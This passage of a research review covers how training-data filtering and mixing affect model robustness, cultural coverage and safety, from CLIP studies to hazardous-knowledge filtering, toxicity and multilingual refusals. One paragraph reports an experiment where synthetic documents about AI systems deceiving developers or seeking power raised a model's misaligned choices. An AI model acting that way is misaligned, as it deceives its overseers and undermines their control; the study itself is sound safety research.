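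Strict selection did slightly better than looser selection in a fine-tuning experiment. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on 1.145 million strictly selected examples averaged 68.8 over six benchmarks, while one fine-tuned on 1.833 million more loosely selected examples averaged 68.0. The model trained on the stricter set scored 3.5 points higher on a test of varied reasoning tasks and 2.2 points lower on mathematics. This result has little bearing on pretraining, because fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond, and a bad example gives it a bad answer to imitate.

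### Choosing a filter on a limited budget

A developer with enough compute to train on 15 trillion tokens can't use all of a 240-trillion-token crawl. Without a filter, it would train on a random 6% of the crawl, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important at such budgets. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so training on 15 trillion would take about four passes. At roughly that point, repeated tokens start to be less useful than new ones, which gives the developer a reason to loosen the filter.

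Whether a compute budget is large depends on how much text is available. Fang and colleagues used about 2 × 10^22 operations for their largest models. This is far more than the compute at which the 1-billion-parameter model did better with the unfiltered 10-billion-token pool, but filtering still gave better results because they had plenty of text. The useful figure for a developer is the number of passes over the remaining text that a given filter would require. A small trial can help set a limit on that number. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number of repetitions for code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text hardly depends on how much unique text there is. It also reports that a small model can be used to estimate this number if the ratio of training tokens to parameters matches the full-size run.

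Whether a model is large enough to train on unfiltered data also depends on the size of the pool. An 80-million-parameter model was large enough for the smallest unfiltered pool but too small for one 15 times larger. A model that has to run on a phone, and perhaps any current model, may likewise be too small for the whole unfiltered web. Its developer has good reason to filter strictly, but the choice of filter also determines which uses the model's limited capacity will serve.

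None of these experiments tested models on the tasks of the people whose pages the filters remove. A developer with little compute therefore can't use the results to judge how much a strict filter would hurt performance on an unforeseen use, or whether devoting a few percent of the training budget to randomly chosen rejected pages would prevent this.

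## Training experiments with images and captions

Image models give the cleanest tests of how training data affect performance under changed conditions, because several test sets show the same kinds of object in different ways. The baseline is ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds and household objects. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the same procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the same classes, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of them, and ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Language models have no comparable set of tests, so a drop in score from one text benchmark to another may only mean that the second has harder questions.

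The subject goes back to 2011, when Torralba and Efros showed that a classifier could identify which collection a picture came from. They also showed that models trained on one collection lost accuracy on another, even when both contained the same kinds of object. Mansour and Heckel later showed that a classifier could identify which collection a text came from.

### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the other tests too, so a good score on sketches may only reflect general accuracy. Taori and co-authors proposed a measure that separates the two:

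effective robustness = accuracy under changed conditions − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

The function β comes from a curve fitted to many models trained on ImageNet. It gives the accuracy such a model would normally have under the changed conditions.

Most of these models score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, so β(x) is roughly x − 12. Suppose model P scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, while model Q scores 70% and 64%. β predicts 63% for P and 58% for Q on ImageNetV2, so P's effective robustness is 63 − 63 = 0 and Q's is 64 − 58 = 6 points, even though Q is less accurate on ImageNet. Like Q, OpenAI's CLIP models score only about 6 points lower on ImageNetV2. A model can have high effective robustness without being useful, since random guessing is no less accurate when conditions change.

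### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web images. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest match. Its training differed from that of earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness.

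- **Dataset size.** They relied on earlier studies, in which training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.
- **Learning from language.** They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.
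- **The training objective.** CLIP's objective, which compares examples with each other, is called contrastive. Other contrastive methods, when applied to ImageNet pictures alone, produced little or no effective robustness.
- **The phrases used for classification.** In over a hundred trials with different wordings, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would if the model guessed more often.
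- **The training distribution.** This was the only cause left, and they also had direct evidence for it.

The direct evidence came from YFCC, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% under changed conditions. Fang and colleagues then trained a second model that had no language component. They trained it first on the pictures alone, then on class labels for the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The second model scored 35.7% and 18.8% on the same tests, with effective robustness close to CLIP's and above that of ImageNet-trained models.

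This is good evidence that the choice of pictures matters more than the way a model learns from them. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to the greater diversity of web pictures. That explanation is less certain, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways and they didn't vary diversity while holding the rest constant.

### Whether CLIP had already seen similar pictures

A simpler explanation is that web data contain pictures much like those in the tests. LAION has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, while ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of 0.04%. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that a CLIP model correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-identical counterparts in LAION, but 35% of those with the least similar counterparts.

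To test whether such pictures explain CLIP's robustness, they combined 200 million LAION pictures with the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they found the closest ImageNet training picture and removed every LAION picture that was closer to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total, and left a training set no more similar to the test than ImageNet is.

A CLIP model trained on what remained scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. The highly similar pictures therefore account for about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP had beaten that baseline.

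The training data still contained many sketches. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed the LAION pictures most like it but kept sketches of cats and other animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose not to remove every sketch because they found no clear boundary for the category, which might include tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs. Their result shows that CLIP doesn't need close matches to the test pictures, but not how it would do if a filter had removed all sketches, which is the problem of coverage.

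They also found that training on the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to six ImageNet tests gave about the same accuracy as training on all 200 million. They suggest that the dissimilar pictures act like noise. But they measured accuracy on the same tests they had used to select the pictures, and the discarded pictures may matter for uses unlike ImageNet.

### Mixing sources

If diversity makes models robust, combining several sources should help. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (general web pages), RedCaps (Reddit), Shutterstock (stock photographs) and WIT (Wikipedia).

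No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and training on RedCaps gave the most robust models on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on ImageNet-R, while all six sources gave similar results on ImageNetV2. A developer who checked only ImageNetV2 would have concluded that the choice of source made no difference.

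Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and compared them with models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. The mixture gave effective robustness between that of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs didn't change this, and varying the proportions moved the robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Mixtures of more than two sources gave similar results.

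They explain this with a simplified model that sorts examples into two classes. Each source teaches the model a direction θ in the space of inputs, and each test has a direction of its own. The closer the two directions, the higher the accuracy. Write Φ⁻¹ for the function that converts an accuracy into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For large samples,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on test 2) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on test 1)

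slope = [cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁]

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the tests' directions and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how easy each test is. The amount of training data cancels out of the slope. More data of the same kind therefore improve accuracy on both tests without changing the relation between them. Training on two sources teaches a weighted average of their directions, which gives a slope between the two original slopes.

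Suppose photographs lie at 0° and sketches at 60°, and the two tests are equally easy. Sources A and B teach directions of 0° and 20°, respectively, with equal strength.

| Training data | Direction learned | Slope | Accuracy on sketches when accuracy on photographs is 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.50 | 69% |
| Equal parts A and B | 10° | 0.65 | 74% |
| B | 20° | 0.82 | 79% |

Adding A to B makes the data more varied but the model less robust to sketches. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise developers to test each source separately and take more data from the better ones, rather than sampling from everything available.

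That advice suits a developer who knows which changes in conditions to expect. A developer who doesn't know can still have a reason to mix sources, because the best source for sketches may be a poor one for odd camera angles. A mixture of two sources won't be the most robust choice for either condition, but it will do better on each than the worse source would. This hedges in the same way as minimizing the worst excess loss. A larger mixture can also improve accuracy everywhere, even if its effective robustness stays intermediate.

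Breadth can matter more when sources teach different tasks. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined over 200 public datasets into 24 million examples for training models to answer questions about images, including charts, documents and screenshots. On an average of 11 benchmarks, models trained on this collection beat those trained on three earlier open mixtures by 11% to 38% in relative terms. The paper also reports that training on the full range of data led to better generalization than filtering it aggressively. This is compatible with the dilution of robustness, because adding charts to a mixture that has none supplies something the model lacked, whereas YFCC and LAION both already contain ordinary photographs of ordinary objects. FineVision is also larger than the earlier mixtures, so variety may explain only part of its advantage.

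### Filtering for English captions

Developers of image models have often kept only pictures with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filtering using WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web pictures. They trained separate models, similar to CLIP, on pictures with English captions, on pictures with captions in all languages, and on that same multilingual set with the captions translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion examples, and each figure below averages three training runs.

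| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks around the world (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Common objects in six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |

The English-only model scored higher on the two popular benchmarks but lower on the three more international tests. For example, it labeled the Milad Tower in Iran as Toronto's CN Tower. A developer who selected data by ImageNet accuracy would choose the English-only filter.

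Dollar Street records household income, so it also shows how the filter affects poorer and richer households. The English-only model recognized 29.9% of items in homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was already 27.4 points with translated global data, and the filter widened it.

Without translation, global data hardly improved results on Dollar Street or GeoDE. These tests use English class names, so they partly measure how well a model has learned English. Pouget and colleagues also tested the image half of each model alone, by fitting a simple classifier to predict where a picture was taken. With 25 examples per country, the classifier identified the country of 23% of GeoDE pictures using the English-only model and 37% using either global model. The global models had learned more from the pictures about differences between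 places, but a model that is better at recognizing a country isn't necessarily more useful to people there.

### Repairing the loss

Pouget and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of data by changing the order of training. The last three rows below use equal amounts of English and translated global data.

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
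| Translated global only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Global first, then English | 45.3% | 70.7% |
| English first, then global | 48.3% | 68.1% |
| Both mixed throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Training on global data first and English data afterwards kept the full ImageNet score but only a quarter of the gain on landmarks. Giving global data five-sixths of the training raised the landmark score to 45.9%, but this still kept little more than a third of the gain. The landmark test has 1,542 pictures, so the improvement over English-only training is about 32 pictures.

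Mixing global and English data throughout training kept about four-fifths of the landmark gain and lowered the ImageNet score by 0.7 points. This looks like the better compromise for a developer who is starting from scratch and expects international use. For a developer who already has a globally trained model, changing the order takes less compute, because a short final stage on English data is enough to recover the ImageNet score.

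### Translating captions before filtering

The filters that match pictures to captions also favor English, as the audit of DataComp showed. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this preference harms performance even on English tests. The researchers translated all 128 million captions in a DataComp pool into English and then applied the same kind of filter. After translation, most of the highest-scoring pairs had captions originally written in other languages, whereas English captions had dominated before.

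| Training data after filtering | Pairs | ImageNet | Worst region in GeoDE | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Original captions, all languages | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| Translated captions | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Original and translated sets together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

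When models trained ten times as long, the combined set's lead over the original captions grew to 4.2 points on ImageNet and 2.1 on the average. In a comparison that kept the top 30% of pairs in each case, translation raised GeoDE accuracy in every region, most of all in Africa, where it rose 5.5 points.

The gain came from selecting different pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pictures that the filter had selected using the original captions and just translated those captions, ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.6% to 30.4%. Translation errors seem to do some harm, but translation also lets the filter accept useful pictures that it would otherwise reject.

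These pictures differ from those with English captions. In a modern version of Torralba and Efros's test, simple classifiers predicted from the picture alone whether its caption was in English. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some differences are in everyday things, such as what a stove looks like.

English-only data gave the best ImageNet score in the WebLI experiments but the worst one here. A likely reason is the amount of data available. The English-only set here had only 16 million pairs, so training used each one about eight times, while WebLI has billions of English pairs. As with text, a strict filter does less harm when plenty of data remains.

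### One hundred billion pairs

These experiments might only show that the datasets were too small. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested this with 100 billion captioned images, ten times as many as the largest dataset previously reported. They removed harmful images and personal information but applied no quality or language filter. They then compared the full set with random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion captioned images. Each model trained on 100 billion examples, so the smaller samples were repeated. The table gives the largest model's accuracy, calculated from their error rates.

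| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture (COCO) | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Where a Dollar Street picture was taken | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Country of a GeoDE picture | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% |

Increasing the training set from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs significantly improved results on the cultural tests, but made no significant difference on the standard Western benchmarks taken together. Results also improved more for rare languages than for common ones. Telugu, for example, accounts for 0.036% of the pairs, so a sample of 10 billion contains 3.6 million Telugu pairs and the full set contains 36 million.

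This qualifies the older finding that dataset size doesn't affect robustness, which came from tests with the same classes as ImageNet. On such tests, the finding still roughly holds. Wang and colleagues matched Dollar Street's household items to ImageNet classes, and accuracy on those items rose by only 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 on ImageNet. Size mattered more for recognizing places, which depends on details that are rare in smaller samples. The experiment doesn't test whether mixing sources dilutes robustness, because all the data came from one collection. The evidence for dilution described above comes from training sets of at most 30 million pairs, although Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2022 that the effect should carry over to larger sets.

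The harm from filtering persisted at this scale. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with a random English sample of the same size. The CLIP-filtered data gave better results on Western benchmarks but worse results on cultural ones. Both sets were in English, so the quality filter itself must have removed useful pictures, beyond any lost through language filtering. Data filtered with a model trained on multilingual web data also gave worse results on the cultural benchmarks.

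Adding more data from the same source didn't correct its imbalances. Given a random ImageNet picture and the labels "Male" and "Female", the largest model assigned "Male" 85.0% of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after training on 100 billion. Changing the proportions helped with languages. Wang and colleagues raised seven rare languages, which together made up 0.8% of the data, to 1% each. Results in those languages improved markedly, while results in common languages fell slightly. For Maori, which started at 0.001%, this meant showing the model each pair about 1,000 times as often. The developers could do this only because they hadn't filtered by language, so the data still contained Maori captions to repeat.

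## Safety experiments: removing harmful text and covering unforeseen requests

To make a model safer, developers remove training text that might teach it something dangerous or offensive, and they add examples of how to respond to risky requests. Both decisions rely on guesses about how the model will be used. Removing a hazardous subject does little harm only if few people need it for legitimate purposes, and examples of safe replies help only if later requests resemble the ones their writers anticipated.

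Many companies filter for safety, but they publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the documentation of an OpenAI model with downloadable parameters, which mentions a filter for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Reflection AI removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from its training text and plans to add detection for individual kinds of harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed several developers' statements and found that none explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result, so they ran their own filtering experiment.

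### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to hazardous biology. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and the filter rejected every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder variant, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and approved nearly half of them, which suggests that much of the text the list alone removes is harmless.

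The tests ask about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. In the public version, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above one treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a subject.

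Filtering had only minor effects on general test scores and caused no net loss outside biology. But O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. Their general tests cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, so these tests wouldn't show, for example, whether the model had become worse at answering a farmer's questions about an outbreak among livestock.

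The gap between filtered and unfiltered models didn't persist when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and both kinds of model did well when they could read the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still understand them. If a developer later gives a filtered model a search tool, the tool can supply some of what the filter took out. This could be useful when a company controls access to its model, because it could connect a specialist database for trusted users only.

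Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about this information fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points).

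When the cutoff was too strict, scores on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. At the chosen cutoff, scores did not drop significantly on these subjects or on tests of prose, code and general knowledge. The researchers picked that cutoff after seeing results for several, so a new test might show a slightly worse trade-off. They leave it to future work to measure how much of the removed knowledge returns when a prompt supplies it.

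One of their filters did well in testing but failed on the real training data. The team had no labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so it had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions classified these best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when the team used Claude as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect a distribution shift between the synthetic documents and the real ones. They used the small model alone for their final filter.

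### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A mostly harmless page can contain a dangerous sentence, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some French from short quotations in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens. In one version, the model wasn't trained to predict those tokens. In another, the researchers also replaced them with a placeholder.

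The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering.

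The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. Answers to consumers' health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, or less (the paper gives a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another).

One of those answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A model trained without medical data may still answer medical questions, so a developer who removes a subject also has to train the model to decline questions about it.

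The results also depend on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter cutoff compensated for the errors in larger models, which could still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data. However, it lowered performance on everything somewhat. They also warn that much larger models might learn a removed subject from the few examples that slip through. Citing O'Brien and colleagues' result on information in prompts, they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

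It is less clear how long the effect lasts if someone trains the model further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still knew less after training on 305 million tokens of related text, and that ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge. *DETER* (2026), which removed medicine from models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, reports that filtering alone lost its effect after about 100,000 tokens. But *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of facts, whereas *DETER* measured average loss on medical articles, which may fall as soon as a model learns their vocabulary and layout. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found filtering reversible at relatively low cost, in models trained on protein sequences, and calls for other safeguards such as controls on access to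 models and data.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to reduce

Removing toxic text from training data can make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web dataset, and text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

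They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt that asked for respectful language. Preference training used pairs of better and worse replies. Steering shifted the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model wrote. The table compares models trained without 4chan text and with 10% of it. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts, and lower toxicity scores are better. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model's general ability.

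| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicity, 0% | RealToxicity, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
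| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean data before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. However, the same steering strength did more damage to the 4chan model, so comparing the models at equal strength can make the 4chan model look better than it is. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model gave similar losses (2.88 and 2.85). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference-training result is more convincing because the losses were nearly equal and the 4chan model did better on both tests.

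Li and colleagues chose 10% because steering worked best at that level on ToxiGen, so the ToxiGen results may look somewhat better than results on new prompts would. Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

A network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The paper defines a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for discussing religion have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from religion, which damages harmless text. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model that has read more toxic text gives toxicity a more separate direction, so a developer can suppress it with fewer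 side effects.

They tested this on a tiny network with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as they added examples of it. In the full-size models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations instead of measuring entanglement directly. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text. That agrees with the explanation but is weaker evidence than the tiny network result.

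A later experiment found a similar pattern in larger models with a different kind of unwanted text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They then asked this model, and one trained without these documents, what an AI assistant would do in various situations, offering one acceptable option and one misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers. The added documents raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. But after both models received the same later training for safety and helpfulness, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned option less often than the other model.

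Tice and colleagues also found that adding such documents in other ways did leave the model worse after the later training. Unwanted text can therefore help sometimes, but neither experiment supports a general rule that more of it is better.

### When the findings conflict

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because models acquire knowledge and propensities from training data in different ways. A scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. But a model can compose an insult from ordinary words without any such knowledge, so removing abusive posts doesn't stop it from insulting people and makes it worse at recognizing when it does.

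*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly report that filtering works better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. The first adds that filtering has failed for some niche scientific topics, so the distinction may hold only for fairly broad subjects. It draws on several of the experiments described here, so it is not independent support for the explanation.

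Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject that barely appears in its training data. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

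They think the placeholder model only had to learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because a model that has read no abusive posts will still have seen nearly all the words in them. This agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found earlier, that models trained on text with little toxicity were worst at recognizing it.

The same explanation implies a limit on knowledge filtering. The filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model did, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Such a model may learn to decline a whole field but not to treat two parts of it differently. A hospital might want a model that explains how infections spread but refuses to help someone cause one. Removing all text on infections would make such a model harder to train, for much the same reason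 that removing insults makes moderation harder.

The findings therefore conflict when the system has to make distinctions within the removed material, but not when the developer only wants the model to lack certain facts and would accept it refusing the whole subject. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't know which case will apply, because a hospital, a moderation company and a school may all build on the same model. Offering several versions could help. For companies that control access, Rathi and Radford propose a filtered model for the public and a complete one for vetted users. They found that most of the effect of filtering arises early in training, so they expect a developer could restore the missing subject later at a reasonable cost.

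### Rewriting and labeling instead of removing

Some researchers rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite pairs of messages from 100,000 4chan discussions, to remove the abuse and keep any useful information. An automatic scorer rated the rewritten messages as less toxic than conversations the same model had invented. Toxicity filters can also discard harmless text about the people insults target, and rewriting might avoid some of that loss. But it removes the abusive wording that Li and colleagues at Harvard found useful for teaching a model to recognize toxicity.

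*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from that project and found that these variants weren't consistently better than unfiltered models at keeping their safeguards after further training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting short judgments into the training text, each stating whether the preceding passage is safe. As with quality labels, the model can learn from a passage and also learn how to regard it. Because the original wording stays in the data, this method should reduce knowledge of hazardous subjects less than removal does.

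### Safe behavior in other languages

The examples that teach a model to respond safely are also a selected sample. Developers have far more of them in English than in most other languages, and the examples cover only requests that someone thought to write down. An English example can improve behavior in Swahili only if the model treats a request in Swahili much as it treats the same request in English.

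*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often Qwen-3-8B, an openly available Chinese model, replied unsafely to harmful requests. In the table, fine-tuning means training on example replies.

| Language | Before further safety training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| Thai | 9.5% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
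| Bengali | 22.2% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 23.2% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 94.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered the average rate across all the languages tested from 21.7% to 17.1%, even though Swahili did not improve. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because the paper also classes Bengali and Javanese as low-resource languages, and the model began with far lower rates in both. On a second set of requests, the rate in Swahili again stayed near 97%, but fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate in Javanese (from 18.0% to 16.6%) and had no effect in Bengali. The failure in Swahili is therefore well supported, but the changes in Javanese and Bengali depend on which requests the researchers used.

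*LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier research in which training on human preferences reduced harmful replies by about 45% in languages with plenty of data and 20% in those with little. *LSR* also notes that organizations in Nigeria, Ghana and neighboring countries are adopting AI systems for health, law and government without safety tests in the languages their users speak.

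*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal activations to find out why refusals don't carry over from English to other languages. Within one language, a literal translation of a harmful request and a version adapted to local culture produced similar activations, but neither set of activations was closely connected to the pattern that harmful requests produce in English. This would explain the missing refusals if refusals depend on the English pattern, though the paper describes its evidence as correlational. The paper also suggests that translating English test questions isn't enough, because people in different places may express harmful intentions in ways no translated list contains.

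### New tasks, new tools and longer tasks

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching files or sending messages. Even a legitimate task can go wrong if the agent deletes the wrong file, and a longer task gives it more chances to make such a mistake. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being safe, the agent would complete 95% of 5-step tasks without an unsafe action but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Real errors aren't independent, since an agent may correct one mistake or build on another, so a developer can't calculate safety on long tasks from results on short ones.

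Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behavior is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them. Suppose a drone learns from a teacher that flies around an obstacle. The teacher passes on the left when the destination is behind the obstacle and slightly to the left, and on the right when it is slightly to the right. If the drone averages these two routes to reach a destination in between, it hits the obstacle. If the teacher instead ignored the obstacle and flew straight to every destination, averaging two of its routes would give almost exactly the route it would take to a destination in between.

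Safety requirements can make the right action change more abruptly as the task changes. A standard measure of this abruptness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. Slutzky and colleagues study a simple mathematical system in which a controller has to withstand disturbances. They prove that in many cases the rule that assigns the best controller to each task has a larger Lipschitz constant when safety is required. Functions with larger constants are generally harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

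They then trained agents to imitate a safe teacher or an unsafe one, using a simulated drone and a small language model that handled customer records. Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks. On new tasks, the agents imitated the safe teacher considerably less well. Some deviations from a safe teacher are harmless, so these results don't measure how often the agents caused harm.

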